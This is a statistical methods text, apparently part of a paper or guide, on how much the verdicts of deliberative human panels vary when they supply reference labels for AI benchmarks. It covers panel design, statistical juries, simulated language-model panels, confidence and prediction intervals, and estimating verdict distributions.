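|---|---|
| Recruitment draw | Whatever affected the whole intake, such as an advert that appealed mainly to retired people |
| Facilitator | Habits of steering, summarising and choosing who speaks next |
| Session | That day's news, the time of day, and anything that members of different panels tell each other over lunch |
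| Briefing materials | The emphasis, omissions and mistakes of one text |

The missing variance can make panels look more reliable than they are. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, calls a condition that every observation shares "hidden and fixed", and illustrates it with a Californian science test in which three raters scored students on practical tasks. The variance between students was 0.298. The interaction between students and tasks was larger, at 0.493, because a student who did well with electrical circuits often did badly with leaves. The residual was 0.148, and differences between raters hardly mattered. If all the students do the same single task, two raters' scores will have a correlation of

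(0.298 + 0.493) / (0.298 + 0.493 + 0.148) = 0.84.

But one rating of one task measures a student's general ability in science with a reliability of only 0.298/0.939, or 0.32. The correlation of 0.84 is higher because it includes the student's luck with the task as if it were ability.

A shared briefing has the same effect on panels. If its author happened to make a strong case against the answer to question 7, every panel will rate that answer lower, and the analysis will count the low verdicts as an effect of the question.

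Giving facilitators a script probably makes verdicts vary less, but the label then applies only to discussions that follow the script. Brennan describes the same trade-off for tests whose tasks are nearly identical, where reliability rises because the test covers less.

### Assigning questions to panels

The table compares three designs for a benchmark with 20 questions, using the variances from the earlier worked example (0.525 for leniency and 1.5 for the remainder). The last column treats the questions as fixed, so it includes only the uncertainty from the panels.

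| Design | Panels | Discussions | Standard error, one question | Standard error, mean of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: 3 panels judge every question | 3 | 60 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Nested: each question gets its own 3 panels | 60 | 60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Duplicated subset: 1 panel judges every question, another repeats a random 5 | 2 | 25 | 1.42 | 0.77 |

With three panels of 12 members, the crossed design needs only 36 people, but each has to sit through 20 discussions, which take ten hours at half an hour each. Tired members may judge the last questions differently from the first, and a panel that has settled on a principle for question 3 may apply it to question 4 without much thought. The design separates leniency from the remainder, but three panels provide little information about how much leniency varies.

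The nested design requires the same number of discussions but 720 people. Because each panel's leniency affects only one question, it largely averages out over the benchmark. The between-panel variance has 40 degrees of freedom, far more than in most studies. The design cannot separate leniency from the remainder.

Many evaluators will want something in between. If each panel judges a block of five questions, 12 panels can give every question three verdicts. This takes 144 people and, as before, 60 discussions. The standard error of the overall mean is 0.26.

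The duplicated subset is the cheapest of the three designs, and the only one in which most labels depend on one panel. It checks those labels but doesn't improve them much. The organisers must choose the subset at random, because duplicating only questions that look difficult would show only how much panels differ on such questions. The NeurIPS experiments duplicated papers within a nested design, where every paper already had its own committee. With a single second panel, the five differences between paired verdicts provide only one observation of how panels differ in leniency.

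Five new panels, one for each repeated question, would be better. The average gap between the main panel's verdicts and theirs would then estimate how lenient the main panel is compared with panels in general. But the standard error of this estimate is √[(0.525 + 1.5 + 1.5)/5] = 0.84, which is larger than the 0.72 by which the main panel's leniency typically differs from the average. Subtracting the estimate from all 20 labels would therefore, on average, add more error than it removes.

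The variance of the five gaps is harder to interpret. It includes the variance in the new panels' leniency once but the rest of the between-panel variance twice, because both panels in each gap contribute to it. If the gaps have a variance of 3.5, the between-panel variance could be as low as 1.8 (if panels don't differ in leniency at all) or as high as 3.5 (if they differ only in leniency).

Raudenbush, Martinez and colleagues (2011), in *Studying the Reliability of Group-Level Measures with Implications for Statistical Power*, recommend a procedure for such cases, using observers' ratings of classrooms, where a fully crossed design is also rarely affordable. The researcher first lists every source of error that probably exists, then the sources that the data can separate, then the assumptions that connect the two lists. The data usually cannot test these assumptions, so the researcher varies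 them and checks whether the decision changes. Here the evaluator would plan once with 1.8 and once with 3.5. With only five gaps, chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of assumption does.

### More questions or more panels

In a crossed design with *k* panels and *n* questions, the panels' contribution to the variance of the overall mean is

leniency/*k* + remainder/(*k* × *n*).

Adding questions reduces only the second term. With three panels, going from 20 questions to 40 lowers the standard error from 0.45 to 0.43. Keeping 20 questions and going from three panels to six lowers it to 0.32. Both options require 120 discussions.

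On the science test, by contrast, adding tasks improves reliability more than adding raters. Five tasks with three raters need 15 ratings per student and give a generalizability coefficient of 0.73, while ten tasks with one rater need only 10 ratings and give 0.82. Effort should go to whichever source of variance is largest. Evaluators who want to compare two models have another reason to add questions, because the models' relative performance varies from one question to the next.

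### Dividing 48 participants

Now suppose that one question matters, the budget allows 48 participants, and the verdict is a mean rating. Let the process variance be 0.5, as if the course of each discussion shifted all its members' ratings together, and let the variance between members be 4. With *k* panels, the variance of the overall mean is

0.5/*k* + 4/48.

The second term is the same however the organisers divide the participants. Only the first depends on the number of panels.

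| Division | Standard error of the mean | Degrees of freedom | Half-width of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 panels of 24 | 0.58 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 4 panels of 12 | 0.46 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 panels of 6 | 0.38 | 7 | 0.9 |

The last column assumes that the standard error the evaluator calculates from the panels' means happens to be correct. The standard error falls by a third between the first row and the last, but the interval shrinks by a factor of eight. Two panels give almost no information about how uncertain their average is, even if that average is quite good.

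A process variance of 0.5 corresponds here to a member correlation of 0.11, which is within the range suggested earlier for citizens who give private ratings. The case for many small panels is stronger if panels influence their members more than this.

Panels also have costs that do not depend on their size, such as the room and the facilitator. If these come to $1,200 per panel and each participant costs $100, a budget of $14,400 pays for eight panels of 6, six of 12 or four of 24. The standard errors are 0.38, 0.37 and 0.41, so there is little to choose between them. The best size is

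√[(cost per panel / cost per participant) × (member variance / process variance)],

which is √(12 × 8), or about ten members.

This formula depends on the process variance, which planners seldom know. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* deals with a similar problem in trials where one of the treatments takes place in groups. When the activity determines the group size, as in some group therapy, the planner keeps that size and calculates only the number of groups, using the largest plausible variances. With panels of 12 and a target standard error of 0.5, an evaluator needs four panels if the process variance is 0.5, but should plan for ten if it could be as high as 2.

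Fixing the size first also makes sense for deliberative panels, because size changes the discussion. In an hour, each member of a six-person panel has ten minutes to speak, compared with two and a half on a panel of 24. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed online groups in which about a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the groups where everybody spoke were smaller on average. The process variance may therefore not stay at 0.5 when panels shrink from 24 to 6. Sampling theory may not settle how size affects variance. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, cite the psychologist Michael Saks, who argued that larger juries are more predictable, and Robert MacCoun, who found the argument plausible but untested because a jury is not just a random sample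 of opinions.

The target value may also change with panel size. Eight panels of 6 give a precise estimate of what panels of 6 conclude, but an evaluator who wants to know what a citizens' jury of 24 would conclude has to convene juries of that size.

### Disagreement without any discussion

Two panels can return opposite verdicts just because they have different members, even if the members don't influence each other. Any claim about the effect of discussion needs this disagreement as a baseline.

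Suppose 60 percent of a population favours yes, and 11 people drawn at random vote without talking. The number of yes votes follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of a yes majority, six or more votes, is 0.75. Two such panels reach opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 37 percent. The table gives this probability for other levels of support and panel sizes.

| Support for yes | Panels of 5 | Panels of 11 | Panels of 25 |
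|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 70% | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% | 2% | 0.1% |

Larger panels do not make verdicts more consistent when opinion on a question is evenly divided, but they help a great deal when 70 percent of people support one answer. At that level of support, a handful of disagreements between panels of 25 would be good evidence that something other than the draw of members was affecting the verdicts.

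To use the table, the evaluator has to know the level of support before discussion, so they need to ask participants for a private answer when they arrive. The comparison also requires many pairs of panels. With 20 pairs and a true rate of 37 percent, the observed rate will often be anywhere between 16 and 58 percent.

The baseline changes if panels must be unanimous. Lawyers face this version of the problem, and Edwards (2026) treats the relationship between opinions in a jury pool and the probability of a guilty verdict as central to deciding whether a trial was fair. In real criminal cases, the method estimates how a coerced confession or a flawed jury instruction would have changed the chance of conviction.

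### Statistical juries

For verdicts on a numerical scale, a computer can produce the baseline by resampling. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) did this with "synthetic" or *statistical juries*, made up of people who had never met. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the method in detail. Its 899 participants were recruited from the voter rolls of a Texas county, and each judged ten cases in which a company had injured a customer. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Others rated how severely it deserved punishment, on a scale of the same length, and the rest named a sum in dollars.

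To form a jury for a case, the program drew 12 answers at random with replacement and took the median as the verdict. Each set contained one jury for each of the 28 versions of the cases, and the researchers created 60 sets for each type of answer. The typical correlation between two sets was 0.87 for outrage, 0.89 for punishment and 0.42 for dollars. Different juries would therefore rank the cases in much the same order of seriousness but award very different sums. With 30 members instead of 12, the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80.

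These correlations are a form of panel reliability, and they are high partly because the cases differed so much. Average punishment ratings ranged from 0.5 to 5.1, nearly the full scale.

An evaluator can apply the method to the private ratings that participants give on arrival. If those have a variance of 4, the means of resampled 12-member panels will have a variance of 4/12, or 0.33. If the real panels' verdicts have a variance of 0.83, discussion has apparently added the other 0.5. The difference can be negative if discussion leads most panels to the same conclusion. Ratings given after the discussion are unsuitable because members have already influenced each other.

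Statistical juries capture only composition variance. They omit variance from the deliberation itself, such as who speaks first, whether someone forgets an argument and how good the facilitator is. They also miss some of the composition variance, because people differ in persuasiveness as well as opinion, and resampling accounts only for opinion.

Schkade and colleagues later measured how much this leaves out. They assigned 3,048 people in Phoenix to 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. The jurors watched a video about one of 15 injury cases and wrote down a personal judgment, then had half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. The juries' dollar awards had a standard deviation of $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the medians of the same jurors' first answers, which are what statistical juries would have returned. The awards varied more than the medians in all 15 cases.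 In about a fifth of the cases, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand. The researchers concluded that their statistical juries had substantially understated how unpredictable awards are.

On the punishment scale, the standard deviation rose only from 2.00 to 2.37. Both figures include differences between cases, which discussion widened by raising the high ratings and lowering the low ones. Some of the increase therefore comes from differences between cases rather than disagreement between juries.

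Sets of real juries had correlations of 0.69 for punishment and 0.24 for dollars. Both are lower than for the statistical juries, which had twice as many members. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that halving the statistical juries would reduce their punishment correlation from 0.89 to about 0.80. The rest of the drop to 0.69 could come from discussion, or from the different cases and participants.

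Much of the extra spread in dollars came from a rise in the awards, since larger sums vary more. In the five most serious cases, median awards averaged $750,000 for individuals and $3.7 million for juries. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) attributes the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Such a shift changes the typical verdict as well as the spread, and resampling first opinions captures neither change. The problem is probably smaller for most panels that rate a model's answers, because they use a scale with a fixed maximum.

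### Simulated panels

Human panels are expensive, but a group of language models can hold a hundred discussions overnight. If the models reproduced human discussion, their verdicts would include the process variance that statistical juries leave out.

Shao tested this with 100 recorded groups of people who had worked on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each AI agent received the answer that one person had given before the discussion. The agents then held their own discussion without seeing the human one. Shao ran a DeepSeek model in chat and reasoning modes, and checked the result with a model from another family.

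The agents agreed far more often than the humans did. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, all members ended with the same answer in 51 percent of the human groups, 85 percent of the chat groups and 96 percent of the reasoning groups. At the end, only 35 percent of agents in chat mode and 17 percent in reasoning mode still held the opinions they were supposed to represent. Reasoning agents that could not see each other's messages still agreed in 91 percent of groups, because they solved the puzzle for themselves. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, they agreed in 99 percent of groups, and in most of those the shared answer was wrong.

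Simulated groups whose members agree too much may differ either too much or too little from each other. Shao's figures allow a rough calculation if we count correct consensus, wrong consensus and no consensus as three possible verdicts.

| Groups | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | No consensus | Two random groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11% | 13% | 76% | 39% |
| Chat mode | 54% | 32% | 14% | 59% |
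| Reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 4% | 28% |

The human row overstates the lack of consensus because it counts the last recorded answers of people who never joined in. The two simulated rows can be compared, and one shows twice as much disagreement as the other, even though both use the same 100 groups and the same underlying model. If an evaluator used these agents to estimate the variance between panels, the estimate would depend mainly on the mode.

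Shao warns that running more simulations cannot average out such an error. Its direction may also be unpredictable. In a small test with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, a topic with no correct answer, the agents converged less than the students did.

Evaluators most need panels for questions without a correct answer. The evidence on such questions comes from *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), which covers 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. People and agents filled in the same questionnaire before and after discussion, and Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' answers. This distance fell from 18.8 to 17.6 in human assemblies, while among agents it started at about 6.5 and rose slightly. Agent groups that mixed models from different companies started at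 about 9.5.

If agents hardly differ initially, composition variance will be low because it makes little difference which five of them form a panel. Simulated panels will then agree with each other for a reason that does not apply to people.

Flechtner also tried giving each agent a persona based on a cluster of real participants' answers. This raised the initial diversity to 27.7, well above the human level. In the human assemblies, discussion had increased agreement about which policies to prefer. After discussion, the agents with personas agreed more about the underlying considerations but not about the policies. This pilot had only 60 runs on three topics. Both experiments used models from late 2025. Newer models might behave differently, but that would need testing against human groups again.

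Some results for simulated deliberation are much better. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies discuss questions such as the number of disks in a jar and the merits of conference papers. Discussion made their answers more accurate than averaging did, while groups of copies of one model gained nothing. But high accuracy doesn't make simulated panels suitable for estimating how much human panels vary, because panels that always found the correct answer would have no variance between them.

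Mixing human and simulated panels is riskier than using either kind alone. Suppose an evaluator has three human panels and adds 97 simulated ones with the same spread, but the simulated verdicts are one point too high on average. If the standard deviation between panels is 0.91, the combined mean is 0.97 points too high, yet its apparent standard error is only 0.09. The three human panels alone would have given an accurate standard error of 0.53.

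Simulations can still help with preparation, for instance by exposing an ambiguous question before the human panels meet. They might also predict which questions will divide human panels, so that the organisers can run more replications on those questions. Testing such predictions requires comparing them with replicated human panels on questions not used to tune the simulation. Shao had 400 human groups for tuning and another 100 for testing.

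## Reporting uncertainty on a deliberated reference score

Suppose an evaluator convenes four panels of 12 people to judge one question on a scale from 0 to 10. After discussion, the panels' mean ratings are 6.1, 7.0, 5.2 and 6.5, and the members' ratings within each panel have a standard deviation of 1.0. The reference score is the mean of the four verdicts, 6.2. The same data give several 95 percent intervals around that score, depending on what the evaluator wants to know.

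### Which interval answers which question

| Question | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| How precise would the mean be if the 48 people had never met? | 0.17 | 5.9 to 6.5 |
| What is the average verdict of all the panels this protocol could produce? | 0.38 | 5.0 to 7.4 |
| What would four new panels say on average? | 0.54 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| What would the next panel say? | 0.85 | 3.5 to 8.9 |

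The narrowest interval uses a standard error calculated by dividing the standard deviation of all 48 ratings, 1.17, by √48. This calculation assumes independent ratings, but the panel means vary seven times as much as differences among members would explain. Ratings within a panel have a correlation of 0.33, so the 48 participants provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

The other intervals use only the four verdicts, which have a variance of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. The standard error of their mean is 0.38 and the multiplier for three degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the *confidence interval* for the target value is 6.2 ± 1.2.

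The interval from 3.5 to 8.9 is a *prediction interval* for the next panel's score. That score will differ from 6.2 partly because panels vary around the target value, with a variance of 0.58, and partly because 6.2 is only an estimate of that value, with a variance of 0.58/4. These variances add up to 0.725. The square root is 0.85, and multiplying by 3.18 gives 2.7 points on either side of 6.2.

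Someone who grades models against the reference score needs the confidence interval, because the score is an estimate of the target value. Suppose a model rates the question 4.7. That is below 5.0, so the model is stricter than the average panel, but it is well inside the prediction interval, so a single panel could easily have given the same rating. A hospital whose own committee will review the model's advice needs the prediction interval, because it will face one committee rather than the average of many.

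The interval for four new panels is useful when somebody repeats the whole study. A second team that obtains 4.8 has not contradicted the first, even though 4.8 is outside the first team's confidence interval.

Convening more panels narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 40 panels and the same standard deviation, the confidence interval would be 6.0 to 6.4, but the prediction interval would still be 4.6 to 7.8. *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (2024) makes the same point about medical studies. If the studies' results vary widely, a confidence interval for the average effect is unlikely to contain the effect of a future treatment.

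### Predicting from a few panels

With so few panels, using the familiar multiplier of 1.96 instead of 3.18 would mean that the supposed 95 percent prediction interval contained the next panel's score only about 86 percent of the time. The same difficulty arises in *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of separate studies. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) attributes the poor coverage of conventional intervals in small samples to uncertainty about the variance between studies, which those intervals do not fully account for. In the simulations in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025), intervals that allowed for this uncertainty typically reached 95 percent coverage with more than three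 studies, and those that ignored it typically did not.

Meta-analysis software can calculate prediction intervals, usually with the formula set out in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* This formula predicts the true effect in a new study, without the chance variation among that study's participants. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* considers the true effect usually more relevant than the observed effect, which depends on the study's size. For panels, the observed result is more relevant because the verdict is the mean of those 12 people's scores and the protocol fixes their number. The interval should therefore include the chance variation in who is selected. The common formula also takes its multiplier from *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, an ad hoc adjustment that would widen the four panels' interval to 2.8–9.6.

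Both kinds of prediction interval assume that verdicts follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with four panels. A simpler interval runs from the lowest to the highest earlier verdict, and it assumes only that the next panel is as likely as any of the others to give the highest or the lowest score. The chance that the next verdict falls within the range of *k* earlier verdicts is then (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). For four panels this is 60 percent, so 5.2 to 7.0 is a 60 percent prediction interval. A 95 percent interval of this kind would require 39 panels.

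With only two panels, the confidence interval for a single question is almost useless. In 16 American teacher-licensing tests, two panels of up to 25 educators each recommended a pass mark for each test (Tannenbaum, 2011, *Setting Standards on The Praxis Series™ Tests*). The standard error of the two panels' mean, which is half the difference between their marks, averaged 1.29 points and never exceeded 2.14. Tannenbaum cites a suggested limit of 2.5 and takes these results as evidence that other panels would recommend similar marks. But two panels leave only one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, and a standard error of 1.29 gives an interval of about 16 points on either side of the mean.

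The 16 tests together better support his conclusion. If panels vary equally on all of them, the published average and range imply a standard deviation between panels of about 2 points, with 16 degrees of freedom. The interval for a test's pass mark then extends about 3 points on either side.

### When there is only one panel

If the budget had paid only for the panel that scored 6.1, the textbook formula would give an interval of 5.5 to 6.7, based on the spread among its 12 members. But the variance between panels can't be estimated from a single verdict. The evaluator can instead take a range of values for that variance from comparable panels, such as those in the replication studies described earlier, and show how uncertain the score would be under each.

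Reviewers of medical evidence already do something similar. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, explain how to correct a trial that assigned whole groups to a treatment but analysed individuals as independent. In their example, a correlation of 0.02, borrowed from a reliable outside source, reduces a sample of 625 children in 21 classrooms to an effective sample size of 397. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce it to 256. Higgins and colleagues advise reviewers who borrow a correlation to test whether their conclusions hold under other values.

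Two changes are necessary before applying this method to a single panel. The correlations below 0.05 that Higgins and colleagues describe as typical may be too low for people who deliberate. The design effect must also multiply the variance of ratings across *all* panels, whereas a single panel shows only the variance among its own members. If that variance is *W*, the panel has *m* members and the borrowed member correlation is ρ, then

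between-panel variance = *W* × [ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/*m*].

Here *W* is 1 and *m* is 12. With ρ = 0.67, the between-panel variance is 2.03 + 0.08 = 2.11, so the standard deviation is 1.45. Multiplying the panel's own standard error by the square root of the design effect would give only 0.84.

| Borrowed value | Standard deviation between panels | 95 percent interval for the target value |
|---|---|---|
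| Member correlation 0.02 (citizens, private ratings) | 0.32 | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| Member correlation 0.15 (citizens, private ratings) | 0.51 | 5.1 to 7.1 |
| Standard deviation from the grant panels, rescaled | 1.2 | 3.7 to 8.5 |
| Member correlation 0.67 (grant panels) | 1.45 | 3.3 to 8.9 |

Each interval treats its borrowed value as exact, so the multiplier is 1.96. The model's rating of 4.7 differs significantly from the target value if the panel resembles citizens who rate privately, but not if it resembles the grant panels. The conclusion changes at a standard deviation of 1.4/1.96 = 0.71, or a member correlation of 0.30. An evaluator can report this threshold and let readers judge whether the panel is likely to fall above or below it.

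The paper should call this a *sensitivity analysis*. The table shows what would follow from each assumption, but the panel's data provide no evidence about which assumption is correct. Quoting only one of the intervals would present an assumption as a finding. A Bayesian analysis could combine the rows by giving each value a prior probability, but the result would depend almost entirely on those probabilities.

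The table also depends on which panel the evaluator happened to convene. If the evaluator had convened only the panel that scored 5.2, the model's 4.7 would have fallen inside the interval under every borrowed value.

The standard deviation of the private ratings given on arrival is another value to try. If it was 1.8, the baseline standard error without discussion would be 1.8/√12 = 0.52 for a panel of 12 people. MacCann and Stanley put the standard error about 25 percent higher for a panel whose verdict is the median.

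The formula with *W* fails if the panel had to agree, because members then finish with nearly identical ratings. *W* is close to zero, and so is the calculated variance between panels for any plausible borrowed correlation. In that case, the evaluator should borrow a standard deviation between panels directly.

A study's second panel does not always replicate the first. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, senior panels judged 20 cases again, but the researchers had chosen the cases where the first panels and the models disagreed most, and the senior panels could see both sides' diagnoses. Another panel re-scored 30 of the models' diagnoses without seeing the patients' records, using the first panels' diagnoses as the correct answers. This tested how consistently panels apply a reference diagnosis, but not whether they would arrive at the same one. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*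 is much closer to a replication, because its organisers chose the 20 shared patients at random and the two panels reviewed them independently.

Bertens and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, in which the same panel judges some cases again without seeing its earlier decisions. This can reveal process variance if the members have forgotten the cases, but it doesn't measure composition variance.

### Why consensus is not precision

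Two labels may start from the same split among panelists, but one that the whole panel later approves looks more certain than one with two dissenters. *From risk classification to clinical action* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five public chatbot interfaces, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4, on preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Five experienced clinicians first judged 20 patients' cases independently, then met to resolve their disagreements. All five approved the final answer key, which the researchers fixed before collecting the models' responses.

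Before they met, the clinicians were unanimous on the patient's risk category in all 20 cases, which is unsurprising because an international guideline determines the category by rule. On referral, where they chose among four options, their first votes were unanimous in 11 cases, split four to one in 4, and three to two in 5. The answer key has one fixed answer for each case, however divided the first vote was.

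By a rough calculation, a panel of five other experts would have a 39 percent chance of favouring the other option after a three-to-two vote, a 20 percent chance after a four-to-one vote, and a 6 percent chance after a unanimous one. This assumes that there are only two options, that the majority decides, and that any level of support among experts was equally likely beforehand. Over the 20 cases, the expected number of different labels is between three and four. Each interface differed from the key on the need for referral in two or three cases, so another panel might have differed from it about as often. Discussion could make panels more consistent than this, for instance if it reliably brought out a fact that some members had overlooked, but there is no way to know from one panel.

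The study's figures for reviewer agreement and interface accuracy do not measure the key's reliability. Two reviewers who scored the 100 responses against the key agreed perfectly on referral, with a kappa of 1.0. This shows that the key is easy to apply, but a key with the opposite answer in all five disputed cases would be just as easy to apply. For risk category, each interface matched the key in 20 of 20 cases, with a 95 percent interval of 83.9 to 100 percent. The interval reflects the small number of patients, but it is calculated as if the key were correct. That is reasonable for risk category, where the judgment was unanimous and rule-based, but less so for referral.

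Uncertain labels do not explain most of the models' disagreements with the key. Twelve of the 100 responses differed from it on some aspect of referral, and only three of those were on cases with a three-to-two vote. Excluding the five such cases leaves 9 of 75, which is still 12 percent. The clinicians had agreed from the start on the case that most interfaces got wrong. Wen and colleagues could establish this only because they had kept the first votes. They recommend that future benchmarks do the same and report how often a model agrees with the initial majority.

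Discarding disputed items can likewise make labels look more certain than they are. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) note that adjudication, in which an expert settles a disputed label, usually happens once and counts as final. They had two medical experts independently judge 114 passages from chatbots' answers for factual errors. The experts agreed on 81 percent, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, because they found errors in nearly all the passages and would often have agreed by chance. That figure compares individuals, so it doesn't carry over to panels. Cecil and Freedman built reference labels from the experts' decisions but left out passages on which the two disagreed. A score against such labels doesn't measure how a model does on the passages that experts find hardest to judge.

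*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows that a benchmark can have definite labels and still include a record of how they were decided. Annotators gave each of 120 conversations three yes-or-no labels and disagreed about at least one label in 62 conversations. They settled the 80 disputed labels in a meeting and wrote a justification for each. The published data include the original labels, so anyone can recalculate a model's score without the disputed ones.

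### What to report

Existing guidelines do not quite cover panels that supply labels. The ACCORD guideline, for example, is for studies whose main purpose is to reach a consensus. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) states that it was not designed for consensus steps inside another kind of study. Bertens and colleagues do list what to report about a diagnostic panel, including its members, the information they received and how they decided. Only seven of the 81 studies they reviewed gave an agreement figure for decisions a panel made together.

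The checklist below adds what a reader needs to judge the uncertainty of a reference score, with entries for the four panels.

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Number of panels and of members in each | 4 panels of 12 |
| What the panels shared | Briefing materials; recruitment, facilitators and sessions were separate |
| Ratings before and after discussion | Mean 6.0 before and 6.2 after; standard deviation within panels 1.8 before and 1.0 after |
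| Every panel's verdict | 6.1, 7.0, 5.2, 6.5 |
| Variance components, with 95 percent intervals | Standard deviation between panels' verdicts 0.76 (0.43 to 2.8); among members of a panel 1.0 (0.83 to 1.3) |
| Population of panels to which the claim extends | Panels of 12 adults from the same region, with the same briefing and private final ratings |

Hewitt and colleagues give the number of participants in each of their four Deliberative Polls, which ranges from 393 to 962. They acknowledge that noise in the polls' results probably makes the association between the models' influence and the polls look weaker than it is, but readers cannot work out how much weaker from the number of participants alone.

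The claim extends only as far as what the panels shared allows. In the teacher-licensing studies, the first panel wrote a description of a barely qualified teacher, and the second panel had to use it. The same researcher led both panels. Tannenbaum explains that this was deliberate, so that only the educators would differ. His standard errors therefore show how closely panels agree when they start from the same description. A panel that wrote its own description might have set a different mark.

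The before-and-after ratings help readers distinguish agreement that members already had from agreement they reached during deliberation. Listing all four verdicts takes one line and lets readers calculate any of the intervals themselves.

Anyone making a prediction must also state which future panels it covers. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* limits predictions to new studies that are "sufficiently similar" to the earlier ones. For panels, this means nothing known in advance should distinguish the next panel from the first four. If the first four consisted of patients, a panel of physicians would not qualify. Neither would a panel that met after a widely reported scandal about the treatment under discussion.

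In a paper, the result could read:

> Four separately recruited panels of 12 adults used the same briefing and gave mean ratings of 6.1, 7.0, 5.2 and 6.5 after discussion. The reference score is 6.2 (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 7.4, with panels as the unit of analysis). We predict that another such panel would give a mean rating between 3.5 and 8.9 (95% prediction interval).

With only one panel, it could read:

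> One panel of 12 adults gave a mean rating of 6.1 after discussion. We cannot estimate from one panel how much panels differ, so we ran a sensitivity analysis using between-panel standard deviations from other studies. The 95% interval for the average verdict of such panels was 5.5–6.7 with the lowest standard deviation (0.32) and 3.3–8.9 with the highest (1.45).

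## Turning several panels' verdicts into a distribution

Suppose five panels consider whether a medical chatbot may tell patients their chances of survival before a doctor has spoken to them. Four answer "permissible" and one answers "impermissible". An evaluator could use the majority answer as the label and ignore the dissenting panel, or could estimate the *verdict distribution*, the probabilities with which panels of this kind would return each verdict. With two possible verdicts, the distribution is determined by a single number, π, the share of all possible panels of this kind that would answer "permissible". The evaluator can then ask a model how likely a panel is to answer "permissible" and compare its reply with the estimate of π.

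### Verdicts and individual opinions

If 60 percent of people think something is permissible, the share of panels that reach that verdict is usually not 60 percent. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each of 17,280 people would rate an online comment, then drew many simulated juries from them. In a sample output, 8 of one jury's 12 members (67 percent) vote "toxic", but 85 percent of the juries reach that verdict. The simulated jurors never talk, so any tendency for verdicts to be more lopsided than individual votes comes from majority rule, as it did for the panels that voted without discussion.

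Discussion can sharpen the split further or shift it. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries. In one of them, researchers interviewed jurors from 225 real trials and found that the majority on the first ballot prevailed more than 90 percent of the time. In another study, however, two-thirds majorities for acquittal prevailed much more often than two-thirds majorities for conviction.

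The psychologist James Davis described such patterns with a *social decision scheme*, which gives the probability of each verdict for every possible split of initial opinions. The table compares two schemes for panels of five when 60 percent of the population favours "permissible". In the cautious scheme, a three-to-two majority for "permissible" wins half the time, while any majority for "impermissible" wins.

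| Members who initially favour "permissible" | Chance of this split | Verdict "permissible", majority rule | Verdict "permissible", cautious scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 34% | Always | Always |
| 3 | 35% | Always | Half the time |
| 0 to 2 | 32% | Never | Never |
| All splits together | 100% | 68% | 51% |

The same opinions give a π of 0.68 or 0.51, depending on the scheme. An evaluator who wants to predict verdicts from a survey therefore has to know which scheme applies, and finding that out takes many panels.

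Most recent work on disagreement in AI evaluation concerns individual annotators who label the same item without talking to each other. Researchers call the resulting distribution of labels a *soft label*. Much of the mathematics also applies to panels, but a soft label from five individuals does not estimate the distribution of verdicts across panels.

### Estimating a probability from five verdicts

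For a given π, the probability that four panels answer "permissible" and one does not is proportional to π⁴(1 − π). With a uniform prior on π, the posterior is proportional to the same expression, so it is a *beta distribution* with parameters 5 and 2. Its mean is 5/7, or about 0.71, and its middle 95 percent runs from 0.36 to 0.96.

If *y* of *k* panels answer "permissible", the posterior mean is (*y* + 1)/(*k* + 2), as if there were two more panels, one returning each verdict.

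| Panels that answer "permissible" | Posterior mean | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.996 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.77 | 0.58 to 0.92 |

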